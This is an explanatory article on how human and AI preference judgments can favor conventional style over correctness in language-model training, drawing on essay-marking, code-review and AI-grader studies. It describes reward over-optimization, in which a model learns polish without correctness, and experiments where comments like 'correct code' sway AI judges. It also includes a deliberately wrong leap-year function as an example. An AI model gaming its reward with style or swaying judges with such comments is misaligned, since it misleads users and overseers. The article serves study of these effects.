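# Reward signals that favor conventional style over correctness, and what they do to language models

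## How a taste for familiar style can enter a model's training

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their knowledge by predicting text. They learn much of their manner in a later stage, in which people judge which of two answers is better. Developers turn many of these judgments into a numerical reward and train the model to increase it. If the judges tend to prefer conventional style, a model can raise its reward by writing that way, even where its answers are wrong. *Conventional style* here means wording, register, layout or coding idiom that is usual for its kind of text, such as a formal register or a tidy layout, whatever the text says. *Correctness* means that the answer is true, the argument is sound, or the program does what the user asked.

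### From text predictor to assistant

Training first produces a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, answered the same prompt in two sentences. *Post-training* is all the training between the base model and the assistant.

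*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training method that later ones build on. OpenAI used it to produce InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers to a range of requests, and the researchers trained the base model GPT-3 to imitate them, using some 13,000 prompts. This step is called *supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT. It teaches a model to reply to a question instead of continuing it, but imitation alone doesn't teach the model which of two passable replies is better.

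The researchers used comparisons for that. The model generated several answers to the same prompt, and the contractors ranked four to nine of them at a time. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each pair becomes a *preference label*, a record that someone judged one of two answers to the same prompt better. The people who make these judgments are called *annotators*.

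Ouyang and colleagues then trained a *reward model* on the labels for 33,000 prompts. They took a fine-tuned language model and removed the last layer, which normally produces words, so that the network output a single number for any prompt and answer. In the last step, the assistant wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the assistant from drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. The contractors labeled nothing in this step, so the scores depended on whatever the reward model had learned from their earlier choices.

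Current training recipes have more stages. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 used about a million example answers, then about a million preference pairs, then a short run on roughly 10,000 prompts with *verifiable rewards*. These rewards come from a check such as a unit test or a known answer and involve no judgment of style. DeepSeek relied far more on verifiable rewards to train R1, a model meant to reason at length, but still added reward models of general preference in the final stage. Some methods skip the reward model and learn directly from the labels. The term *preference optimization* covers methods with and without a reward model. Many labels now come from *AI judges*, general language models that developers prompt to grade or compare answers, although Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference*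 (2025) reports training both conventional reward models and newer generative ones, which write a critique of an answer before scoring it.

### How comparisons become scores

The usual link between labels and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write *r*(A) and *r*(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers A as

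$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The bigger A's lead in score, the more often judges should pick A. Equal scores give A an even chance. With a lead of one point, A should win about 73% of the time, and with a lead of three points, about 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

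Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the choices recorded in the labels likely. For each pair, the training loss is −log *P*(chosen answer wins). Reducing this loss raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The change is proportional to the probability that the reward model had given to the rejected answer winning, so the scores barely move if the chosen answer was already very likely to win.

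The formula has no term for correctness. A label records which answer the annotator preferred, but not why. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. Annotators also disagree with each other. In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues found that two labelers agreed about 73% of the time. Random disagreement does limited harm, because individual errors tend to cancel out over thousands of labels. But a bias that most annotators share remains, and the reward model learns it along with their other preferences.

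### Two functions for leap years

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that tests whether a year is a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. A model offers this answer:

```python
def is_leap_year(year: int) -> bool:
    """Return True if the given year is a leap year."""
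    return year % 4 == 0
```

It also offers this one:

```python
def f(y):
    r = 0
    if y % 400 == 0:
        r = 1
    else:
        if y % 100 != 0:
            if y % 4 == 0:
                r = 1
    if r == 1:
        return True
    else:
        return False
```

The polished function has a descriptive name, type hints and a line of documentation, but it is wrong for 1900, while the clumsy function has none of these and is right for every year. An annotator could easily miss the error because the two functions agree on every year from 1901 to 2099. If the annotator tries 2023, 2024 and even 2000, both functions will appear to work, and the polished one will be much nicer to read.

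Annotators often have little time to check answers closely. The labor union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. About 69% had to meet an estimated time per task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One former worker at the data company Outlier described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on a text as long as an essay. The survey reached respondents through worker networks and social media, so the proportions may not hold for the whole workforce, and some respondents rated search results or moderated content instead of comparing answers. Google told contractors who graded Bard, its chatbot before Gemini, that for some answers they could rely on current knowledge or a quick web search and need not perform "a rigorous fact check", according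 to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which drew on reporting by Bloomberg.

The hurried annotator picks the polished function, which is wrong, and the choice enters the dataset as one preference label. If 60 of 100 annotators make the same choice, the scores that best fit their labels are higher for the wrong function by the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41 points.

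What a reward model learns from one pair depends on the many other pairs it is trained on. The two functions differ in documentation, type hints, naming, length, and the rule about centuries, and one label cannot show which of these mattered. But documentation and sensible names appear in thousands of other coding comparisons, while the century rule appears in very few, so the reward model is most likely to pick up the features that recur. The assistant then gets slightly more reward for every documented function it writes, on any subject. Its mistake about 1900 can persist without being rewarded itself if the reward model favors polish and penalizes the mistake too little to correct it.

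Verifiable rewards are attractive because a unit test that includes the year 1900 would immediately show which function is correct. But both functions would pass a test that covers only recent years, and no test exists for many other requests, such as those for advice, explanations, summaries and most essays.

### Part of quality, evidence of quality, substitute for quality

Annotators can be right to prefer polished answers, because style is sometimes part of quality. Documentation makes the leap-year function easier for other programmers to read and change, so if both functions were correct, an annotator should choose the polished one. With a poem, style is most of what there is to judge. Developers want this kind of judgment too. In a statement quoted by Android Authority, Google said that its raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. Google added that the ratings do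 not directly change its algorithms, so not every rating is a training label.

Style can also be evidence of quality. Careful people tend to write carefully, and a programmer who documents a function may also have tested it. An annotator with five minutes and no way to check the code is right to consider style. Polish then serves as a *proxy*, a measurable feature that stands in for quality, and it improves the labels as long as the two are correlated.

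The fault is using style as a substitute for quality, so that the better-looking answer wins although its content is worse. One test is whether the annotator would stand by the choice after learning that the polished function gets 1900 wrong. Most would presumably reverse it. The case is a little less clear for a user who only handles dates between 1950 and 2050, who gains readability from the polished function and loses nothing. But the request was for a leap-year test, and the function isn't a correct one.

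These distinctions limit what any piece of evidence can prove. If annotators favor the more polished of two equally correct answers, they have a preference for style that may be harmless. To show substitution of style for correctness, a study has to test cases where the more polished answer is less correct, or show that a preference found between equally correct answers also affects choices between answers that are not equally correct.

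When training rewards a sign of correctness, a model can learn to produce the sign without becoming more correct. In an invented example, half the functions that people write are documented, and 80% of the documented functions are correct, compared with 50% of the others. An annotator who cannot check the code is right to prefer documented functions. Suppose a model starts with the same mix, and training teaches it to document everything but fixes no bugs. Every function now looks like one from the 80% group, but only 65% are correct, the same as before training. Documentation was evidence of correctness in the human code because careful programmers produced both. The model learned to add documentation without taking more care, so documentation no longer helps the annotator identify correct code.

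Training may not take this route, but it is likely to when polish is easier to learn than correctness. Polish often is easier, since one pattern of documentation works for every function while each bug needs its own fix. Lambert calls the general problem over-optimization and connects it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it as a means of control. Over-optimization differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimized model gets better at what the reward measures, even on new prompts, but the reward is an inaccurate measure of quality. Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that score well but help no more than shorter ones.

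In a 2022 experiment that Lambert reproduces, Anthropic researchers split a preference dataset in two, trained one reward model on each half, and optimized an assistant against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. The comparison exposes quirks of a single reward model, but it would not expose a taste that the annotators of both halves shared, because both reward models would have learned it.

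Preference training can still improve accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, it invented material 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Annotators do notice many errors, and a reward model can learn from that, so the worry is about the errors they miss. The priorities developers give annotators also matter. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user in the training labels, and asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of it only in the final evaluation.

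### Why people may prefer the familiar

Haste explains why annotators would fall back on style, but not why they would favor conventional style. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, uses cognitive psychology to explain this preference. It proposes that people have a *typicality bias*, a preference for the more typical of two equally correct answers, where typicality is the probability a base model assigns to a text. The paper reports finding this bias in human ratings. The psychological research behind the proposal mostly concerns simpler things than answers to questions, so it gives reason to expect the bias but does not provide an estimate of its size.

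The oldest line of research is on the mere-exposure effect. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) proposed that repeated contact with a thing is enough to make people like it more. When 100 students chose the more favorable word in each of 154 pairs of opposites, the majority chose the more common word in all but 28 pairs. That could be because people talk more about what they like, so Zajonc's experiments are stronger evidence. As Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* describes, he showed people nonsense words, unfamiliar written characters and photographs of faces up to 25 times each to test whether frequency alone would make people like them more. The effect may also apply to annotators, who have seen the polished function's layout thousands of times.

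A second idea concerns ease of reading. Rolf Reber and colleagues argued in 2004 that people find a thing more pleasing the more easily they can process it. Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer, reviewing the research on this *processing fluency* in 2009, concluded that ease also affects judgments of truth and confidence. Their conclusion comes closest to the fault at issue, because a reader can mistake a text that is easy to follow for one that is right. Many psychologists also use fluency to explain mere exposure, arguing that repetition makes a thing easier to process and that people misread the ease as liking. *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* reports six experiments that count against this as the full explanation, because liking grew more when participants mentally rehearsed what they saw, which the theory does not account for. The dispute is only about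 what causes the preference for repeated things.

The remaining reason is schema congruity, the fit between new information and what a person already expects of its kind. *Verbalized Sampling* cites the psychologist George Mandler, and a 1989 study by Joan Meyers-Levy and Alice Tybout, for the prediction that people accept information less critically when it fits their expectations. But Mandler also held that a mild mismatch can please people once they resolve it, and Meyers-Levy and Tybout found that consumers rated moderately unusual new products above both entirely typical and very odd ones. An annotator with time to spare might therefore enjoy a slightly unexpected answer, but one with five minutes has less chance to resolve the mismatch. Even annotators who do work out the clumsy function, with its single-letter names and nested conditions, get little pleasure from it.

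## Experiments on essay marking

Teachers had to separate style from content long before annotators did. A history teacher marking an exam wants to know what a student understands, but has to judge this through the student's spelling, grammar and organization. Researchers can change these features in an experiment while keeping the content the same. Teachers also mark on a scale, often with a *rubric* (a list of criteria with points for each), so the results can show which judgments the style affected.

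### A polished essay and a complete one

In *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) ran an experiment that resembles the choice between the two leap-year functions. They used two essays responding to an exam question about the history and effects of economic globalization, the influence of information technology, and the role of outsourcing and offshoring. One essay, adapted from a text by professional writers at the Social Science Research Council, was fluent and free of errors but did not fully answer the question. The researchers wrote the other from online sources. It covered every part of the question and gave references, but they inserted 20 errors, such as "iconomy" for "economy".

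The markers were business students and education students, and most of the education students were fairly new teachers. Each person gave one essay a score out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one. The rubric gave 25 points each to organization, synthesis of the argument and understanding of globalization, 15 to the use of sources, and only 10 to mechanics (spelling, grammar and punctuation).

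| Markers | Essay | Mean mark without rubric | Mean mark with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education students | Polished, incomplete | 79.55 | 68.00 |
| Education students | Complete, with errors | 72.78 | 58.50 |
| Business students | Polished, incomplete | 67.83 | 58.38 |
| Business students | Complete, with errors | 73.10 | 59.19 |

Only the education students scored the polished essay higher than the complete one. The business students gave the complete essay 5.3 points more without the rubric and 0.8 points more with it. Rezaei and Lovorn conclude that mechanics strongly influenced the markers, but their evidence comes mainly from the education students.

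More surprisingly, the rubric shifted the comparison toward the polished essay in both groups, by 2.7 points among education students and 4.5 among business students, even though it reserved 90 points for qualities other than polish. Markers also disagreed more when they used it. For the polished essay, the standard deviation of the education students' marks rose from 10.5 to about 15. Hardly any of the markers had been trained to use the rubric, which may be part of the reason.

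The marks for each criterion suggest a *halo effect*, in which one quality of a text influences judgments of another. The polished essay averaged 18.15 out of 25 for understanding globalization, compared with 16.05 for the essay that answered the whole question. It also led on organization and synthesis. Mechanics accounted for only about 2.5 points of its overall lead of 9.4. The mark for sources is the clearest sign of a halo, because markers can reasonably disagree about how well an essay synthesizes an argument but not about whether it contains citations. The polished essay cited no sources, yet it received 8.65 out of 15 on this criterion, almost as much as the 9.29 for the essay with a reference list.

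These figures may be unreliable because several of them conflict. The breakdown by criterion lists 287 marks for the polished essay, although the two groups that marked it had only 156 members in total. It also gives that essay an overall mean of 68.2, but the group means in the table above imply about 62.8. With the rubric, the polished essay leads by 4 points on those group means, not 9.4. The highest recorded mark for sources is 22, although that criterion is worth only 15. The paper reports 326 participants, but its four groups add up to 336.

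A larger problem with the design is that different people marked the two essays, and nobody marked the complete essay without its errors, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the errors. The essays also differ in other ways. The complete one strings together long lists of fragments and mentions Pokémon and Sudoku in its answer about information technology. A marker who ignored spelling could still have found it badly organized.

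### Errors that should not have counted

Older experiments avoided this problem by comparing the marks given to different versions of the same text. Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011) collected this research in *It Is More Than Just the Message* and put the results on a common scale. In an early example from 1927, a researcher named James asked teachers to mark four school compositions, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later the teachers marked the same compositions with the handwriting reversed. The more legible versions scored nine points higher.

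In the 1960s researchers turned to spelling and grammar, and told markers to judge content alone. In 1966 Scannell and Marshall had 66 trainee teachers mark versions of a history essay. Misspelling 3% of the words lowered the mark by 0.59 standard deviations, and ten grammar errors lowered it by 0.48. In 1967 Marshall tested 150 practicing teachers with more errors, and each kind lowered the mark by about half a standard deviation. In 1969 Marshall and Powers tested 70 trainees, who took off 0.32 standard deviations for spelling errors and one standard deviation for 18 grammar errors.

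Graham and colleagues estimate that spelling errors lower an essay's mark by an average of 0.38 standard deviations and grammar errors by 0.56, based on five experiments for each. If marks follow a normal distribution, spelling errors would move an average essay from the 50th percentile to about the 35th, and grammar errors would move it to about the 29th. Some of the pooled experiments asked markers to grade overall writing quality, where a penalty may be fair, but the three from the 1960s did not.

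The penalty does not appear every time. Chase found none in 1968, even with 13% of the words misspelled. In another experiment, 480 teachers marked sixteen versions of the same exam answer that varied in neatness and number of spelling errors, and the marks did not differ significantly. A tidier page does not always help either. In seven comparisons that Graham and colleagues pooled, markers scored typed essays about half a standard deviation lower than handwritten copies with the same errors. Markers in one project said they preferred reading the handwritten versions and gave their writers the benefit of the doubt. The researchers suggested that mistakes count for more in a typed essay because people expect it to be a finished product.

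More recent work has looked at how errors affect each criterion. In *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!* (Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues, 2021), 51 trainee teachers marked four argumentative essays by students learning English. The researchers had prepared two versions of each essay, with one or seven spelling and punctuation errors per 100 words. The additional errors lowered marks on almost every criterion, including those unrelated to spelling. In a second study, the researchers warned some of the trainees about this effect before they began, and those trainees' marks were less biased.

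The warning helped although the trainees had only just received it, so markers have some control over the halo. *Rubrics in the classroom* (Jeong, 2015) gives another reason to think so. Five experienced university teachers in Korea marked 20 short essays by English learners without a rubric, and they mentioned grammar most often when explaining their marks. They then marked five of the essays again with a rubric that emphasized ideas, support and the author's voice. They changed 18 of the 25 marks, and all five teachers gave higher marks on average. One said she had first paid attention to run-on sentences, but with the rubric she was more interested in whether the details supported the idea. The sample was very small, and the increase was not statistically significant for any one teacher. Their teaching experience may explain why they followed the rubric more closely than the markers in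 Rezaei and Lovorn's experiment.

### Scoring programs and nonsense essays

Computers scored essays for decades before large language models existed. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) describes how early programs measured features such as length, sentence complexity and vocabulary variety, and combined them in a statistical model to predict the mark a human would give. This method can work well without evaluating content. In a collection of 24,728 essays by American school students, Kucia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between an essay's length and its human mark. A program that only counted words could therefore account for about half of the variation in the marks.

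Length predicts marks because students with more to say usually write more, but this holds only as long as students are trying to answer the question. In 2001 Donald Powers and colleagues at the Educational Testing Service, which developed the scoring program e-rater, invited writing specialists to write essays that the program would score wrongly. One of them wrote a few paragraphs, repeated them dozens of times and got a top mark. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built BABEL, a program that takes up to three keywords and generates a grammatical but meaningless essay full of rare words. Commercial scoring programs gave its essays high marks. Length and rare words no longer indicated good writing in these essays, just as documentation no longer indicated correct code in the earlier example.

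Modern AI graders process the whole text, and repetition is less likely to raise their marks. In the same collection of essays, marks from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of 0.47 with length, which was lower than the correlation for human marks. But in a set of essays by English learners, the correlation with length was higher for the model's marks (0.33) than for the human ones (0.18).

### AI graders with orders to ignore style

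Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) ran the most direct test of style in AI grading, reported in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, for a total of 180 rewritten answers: once with grammar errors, once in informal language and once with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. In one informal solution to an equation, the student says "boom" before giving the value of *x*.

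Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, graded the originals and the rewritten versions from 1 to 10. Their instructions were to judge correctness and not to penalize grammar, spelling, writing style or informal language. Both still marked the informal versions lower than the originals, Llama by 1.90 points and Qwen by 1.20. Non-native phrasing lowered marks by 1.35 and 0.90 points respectively, and grammar errors by 0.60 and 0.30.

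Mathematics and programming answers lost almost no points for style. The largest penalty that Jadhav and colleagues list for programming is 0.15 points, which could easily be due to chance. Qwen took 0.40 points off mathematics answers with non-native phrasing. This result was statistically significant, but one would expect about one such result by chance in 18 comparisons. The models may have been fairer in these subjects because they could check whether an answer was correct, however it was worded.

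The mathematics result is limited evidence of fairness. Both models gave nearly perfect marks to most of the mathematics answers, which left little room for a bias to show, and their marks had almost no correlation with those the researchers had assigned. The programming result is limited because all three rewritings target a student's English, not the names, layout or documentation that made the wrong leap-year function attractive. AI judges of code may respond differently to those features.

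Each combination of model, subject and rewriting had only 20 answers. That is enough for the main essay results because the penalties were very consistent. Llama's deductions for informal essays had a standard deviation of only about 0.45 points, so most essays lost close to two points. But 20 answers, all written by the researchers, are weak evidence of how the models would mark other essays. Both models date from 2024 and are well behind the best current ones, which may follow such instructions more reliably. Jadhav and colleagues tested no proprietary models.

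The deductions may also not have been entirely unfair. Many courses ask for an academic register as part of the task in an argumentative essay, though these graders were told to give no marks for style. Some of the deduction may still reflect small changes in content, because wording can carry part of the argument. A casual version of "the evidence suggests" might drop the hedge and make the claim cruder. The researchers meant to preserve the content, but they describe no independent check that they had, and this is much harder to ensure in an essay than in an equation.

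All the original answers were correct, so the experiment shows a preference between answers meant to be equally good. It does not show that a polished wrong answer would beat an informal right one. A penalty of nearly two points out of ten could reverse the ranking of two essays whose content scores differ by less than that, but Jadhav and colleagues did not test such pairs.

Kucia and colleagues tested five open models on a much larger set of nearly 40,000 student essays that humans had already marked. Their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, marked both grammar and writing conventions about a point lower than humans did, on a scale from 1 to 5. With the same short prompt, its marks for cohesion were only 0.12 points lower. Its strictness about mechanics isn't a halo effect, because mechanics were what it was asked to judge. When the model gave a single overall mark using a full rubric, it came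 within 0.05 points of the human average on a six-point scale. The researchers point out that their prompts did not mention students' age or language background, which human markers routinely take into account.

### What a rubric rewards

Elaborate language does not always impress human markers. For *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026), Susanto, Woo and colleagues collected compositions from 90 secondary-school students in Hong Kong who were learning English and could use language models for help. The students highlighted the passages that came from a model. An experienced teacher and one of the researchers then marked each composition for content, language and organization.

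Compositions with a larger share of AI text scored as more advanced on readability formulas, which mostly count long words and long sentences, but human markers tended to give them lower marks. The share of text that students wrote themselves correlated most strongly with the mark for organization, followed by content and then language. Susanto and colleagues conclude that the markers cared most about organization and content.

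The correlations don't quite support that conclusion. The total was the sum of the three marks, so the markers didn't decide how much each one counted. Weaker students may also have relied more on AI, so their compositions could have received low marks for reasons unrelated to the AI text. The study is still evidence against the idea that sophisticated vocabulary is enough to earn high marks from a teacher.

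*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, a Korean study by Park and Han (2026), shows how a rubric can build in a preference for conventional style. Three undergraduates in Korean language and literature scored six student essays and 24 essays by four language models. The AI essays averaged 71.79 out of 100 and the student essays 53.44. Two of the 16 criteria, correct spelling and a register suited to the genre, accounted for 8.19 points of that 18.35-point gap, or about 45%. All three readers gave every AI essay full marks for spelling.

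Students had the highest average for creative content and natural Korean phrasing, and tied with the best model for creative expression. But the readers agreed poorly on these qualities, while the spelling criterion had explicit thresholds. The rubric also gave half of its points to expression, whereas the national framework that the readers drew on gives it 10 out of 45. With different weights, the AI essays would probably still have led, though by a different margin, since they also scored higher on content as a whole.

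The readers had helped design the rubric after learning which of an earlier set of essays came from AI, and they guessed the source of each new essay while scoring it. There were only six student essays, so the size of the gap means little for student writing in general. The breakdown is more useful because it shows that conventional style could earn a large share of the points without any reader mistaking it for content. The rubric asked readers to reward that style. Developers who write guidelines for annotators can make the same choice, deliberately or not.

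### From marks to preference labels

Teachers and annotators both judge text that someone else wrote, often quickly and without checking every claim, so the older marking experiments give a rough idea of how large the effect on preference labels could be. Suppose one teacher marks a clean essay and another marks the same essay with grammar errors, and the errors lower the mark by 0.56 standard deviations, the average that Graham and colleagues estimated. If marks follow a normal distribution, the clean version will get the higher mark about 65% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward about 0.6 points higher.

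An annotator who sees both texts side by side is equally strict with each, which removes some of the randomness, so the preference for the clean version could be stronger than 65%. Preferring the clean version is right when the content is identical, but it is a problem when the essay with errors has better content, because that essay would need an advantage of about half a standard deviation to draw level. A direct comparison may also help the annotator notice that one answer covers something the other leaves out, which teachers marking a single essay in Rezaei and Lovorn's experiment could not do.

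Training might also reduce the bias. Of the five experiments on grammar that Graham and colleagues reviewed, the one with trained markers had the smallest penalty, 0.24 standard deviations, but a single experiment is weak evidence. Annotators usually receive guidance too, but many work under time limits that make the instructions hard to apply. A teacher may also have to defend a mark to the student who received it, whereas nobody is likely to contest an annotator's preference label.

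Most of the marking experiments varied spelling, grammar or handwriting. This is their biggest difference from the judging of model answers, which are typed and rarely contain misspellings. Two answers from the same model are more likely to differ in register, length and layout. The spelling experiments show that form can affect how readers judge content, but Jadhav and colleagues, who measured penalties for informal essays, tested something closer to the choices that annotators and AI judges face.

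## Code review: records of human decisions and tests of AI reviewers

Programmers judge one another's work every day, and many of their decisions are public. On GitHub, a platform for developing software together, someone who wants to change a project copies it, edits the copy and submits the edits as a *pull request*. A maintainer of the project then does a *code review*, reading the changes and deciding whether to merge them, ask for revisions or close the request. Maintainers often have to judge code by reading it, as annotators do, but unlike annotators they have to deal with any problems the code causes after it is merged.

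One advantage of studying the effect of style in code rather than in essays is that a researcher can rename every variable in a program, or add a comment, and be sure that the program still does the same thing. Researchers can't be as sure that a reworded essay still means the same thing.

### Measuring how unusual code is

To compare a contribution with a project's habits, researchers in the 2010s used language models much simpler than today's. An *n-gram model* counts how often each token (a name, symbol or keyword) follows the few tokens before it in the project's existing files. From these counts it estimates the probability of each token in a new piece of code. If the code *x* consists of the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, its *entropy* is the model's average surprise per token:

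$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(t_i \mid \text{preceding tokens})$$

Entropy would be 1 bit per token if every token had a probability of one half, and 4 bits if every token had a probability of one sixteenth. Low entropy means that the code resembles the rest of the project. Entropy is therefore roughly the opposite of typicality, except that the model has learned from one project instead of a large part of the internet. Entropy also mixes style with content, because an odd variable name and an unusual algorithm both raise it.

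### What maintainers turn down

*Will they like this?* (Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Bacchelli, 2015) used language models to compare contributions to open-source projects with the projects' existing code. Rejected contributions were significantly less similar to the existing code than accepted ones. More experienced contributors conformed more closely to the project's style.

They also found that less similar contributions were more likely to receive a thorough review. Reviewers could therefore miss a bug in conventional code that they would catch in unusual code, even if no maintainer ever accepts a change because it looks nice.

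Code reviewers often comment on style. Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Natural Coding Conventions*, found that about a third of the code reviews they examined contained feedback on conventions, and almost a quarter contained suggestions about names. In one case at Microsoft, a developer submitted a class with no functional problems, but a colleague objected that the parameter names `res` and `str` were not clear enough and that one line was too long. The developer renamed the parameters `queryResults` and `queryStrings` and split the line before adding the class to the project.

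Zou, Xuan and colleagues (2019), in *How does code style inconsistency affect pull request integration?*, collected 50,092 closed pull requests from 117 Java projects to estimate how much style affects the final decision. They checked the files in each request against 37 rules on names, spacing, comments and layout, both before and after the change. A request was inconsistent with a rule if a file had followed it before and broke it afterward, or the reverse. Untidy code added to an equally untidy file therefore did not count as inconsistent.

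Maintainers merged about 82% of the requests. After controlling for eight other factors, including the size of the change and the contributor's record, the researchers found that maintainers were less likely to merge inconsistent requests and took longer to close them. Both effects were small, at 3.1% for merging and 4.8% for closing time on a standard scale where a small effect starts at 2% and a medium one at 15%. The contributor's number of previously merged requests was a much better predictor, with a coefficient about three times as large. Taken individually, only the rules on tabs and line length reached the 2% threshold for merging.

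Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers attributed to style any effect it shared with the size of a change. Larger changes broke more style rules, with a correlation of 0.74 between inconsistency and the number of files changed. To separate the two, the researchers removed from their measures of size everything that style could explain.

Lenarduzzi, Nikkola and colleagues (2020) examined 4.7 million quality flaws in 36,000 pull requests to 28 Java projects and found that the flaws did not influence acceptance. They used PMD, a program that checks code against general rules, and counted security vulnerabilities and poor design as well as style violations. Their result may differ from that of Zou and colleagues because maintainers care more about whether code looks like their own than about whether it meets an outside standard. The effect Zou and colleagues found was also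 small enough that it could disappear with a different method.

None of these records shows whether the rejected code worked. A newcomer who doesn't know a project's naming habits may also not know that a function has to handle empty input, so the odd style and the bug can have the same cause. Maintainers also reject working code because they don't want the feature. And they may be right to insist on consistent names, since developers spend 80% of their time maintaining code, according to an estimate Allamanis and colleagues cite. Consistent names matter much less in a script that a chat user will run once.

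### Bugs that look strange and bugs that don't

Unusual code also contains more bugs, which gives reviewers a good reason to distrust it. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2016), in *On the “Naturalness” of Buggy Code*, studied 7,139 bug fixes from ten Java projects. They found the fixes by searching commit messages for words such as "bug" and "error", a method that was right 96% of the time in a manual check of 300 messages. They then traced the faulty lines back through the projects' histories and measured the entropy of those lines.

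Buggy lines were significantly harder for the language model to predict than other lines, and their replacements were easier to predict. Inspecting the least predictable lines first found about as many bugs for the same effort as following warnings from PMD or FindBugs, two programs that search for known error patterns. The model had no information about what the code was supposed to do, so familiarity alone is some evidence of correctness.

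However, the study could include only bugs that somebody had noticed and fixed. If familiar-looking code gets less scrutiny, as Hellendoorn and colleagues' results suggest, its bugs are more likely to be missing from the data. Ray and colleagues also found a larger difference in entropy for bugs that programmers fixed quickly. Perhaps ordinary-looking bugs take longer to find, although the quickly fixed ones may have been more serious or obvious.

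A pattern across thousands of bugs also helps little when an idiomatic function contains a logical error. All the code in the polished leap-year function is common, including `return year % 4 == 0`. Its mistake is a missing condition, and missing tokens can't raise the entropy. An n-gram model would probably assign higher entropy to the clumsy but correct function. A reviewer who relied on familiarity would pick the wrong function. Human evaluators have passed incorrect programs in experiments.

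A large modern language model might do better here. It has processed so many leap-year functions that it may assign a high probability to the century rule after `== 0` and a low probability to code that omits it. But this works only because the problem is so common. If the missing condition came from one company's billing rules, the model would have no basis for predicting it.

### Changing the look of a program but not its behavior

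Unlike project records, experiments on AI judges can separate a program's appearance from its behavior. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages. For each problem they chose one correct and one wrong solution written by people, 2,000 programs in total, and removed all comments. Six AI judges read each problem and program, reasoned through the code and decided whether it was correct, without tests or a reference solution.

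The researchers then altered the programs in six ways without changing what the programs did. Three added a comment at the top: the words "correct code", a statement that an expert had written the program, or a statement that a beginner had. The fourth added two or three comments that misdescribed the program's task. The fifth replaced the variable names with random 24-letter strings, and the sixth added an unused function.

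The table covers the Python programs that were incorrect. The first column of figures shows the percentage that each judge accepted as correct before any alteration, and the other columns show the changes in percentage points.

| Judge | Unaltered | "Correct code" | Expert author | Beginner author | False description | Random names | Unused function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9 | +12.1 | +2.3 | −7.9 | −19.4 | +7.7 | −4.1 |
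| GPT-4o mini | 7.3 | +7.5 | −0.6 | −5.1 | −4.1 | +2.7 | −2.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5 | +11.7 | +3.3 | −4.3 | −13.0 | +11.7 | +6.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3 | +15.4 | −0.6 | −6.1 | −4.8 | +11.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5 | +25.4 | 0.0 | −1.4 | −9.5 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3 | +22.9 | +2.0 | −4.3 | −4.3 | +1.9 | −2.1 |

A comment with the words "correct code" made every judge accept more wrong programs. Llama 3.1 70B accepted 42% of them with the comment, up from 17% without it. The judges also accepted more of the correct programs, so the comment made them more lenient in general. Claims that an expert had written the code had little effect.

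False descriptions reduced acceptance of correct programs the most. In Java, GPT-4o accepted 86.5% of the correct programs without them and 59.8% with them. Across all models and languages, these comments changed the judges' accuracy by an average of 15.3 points, compared with 5.6 for the beginner comment, 4.3 for random names and 3.1 for the unused function.

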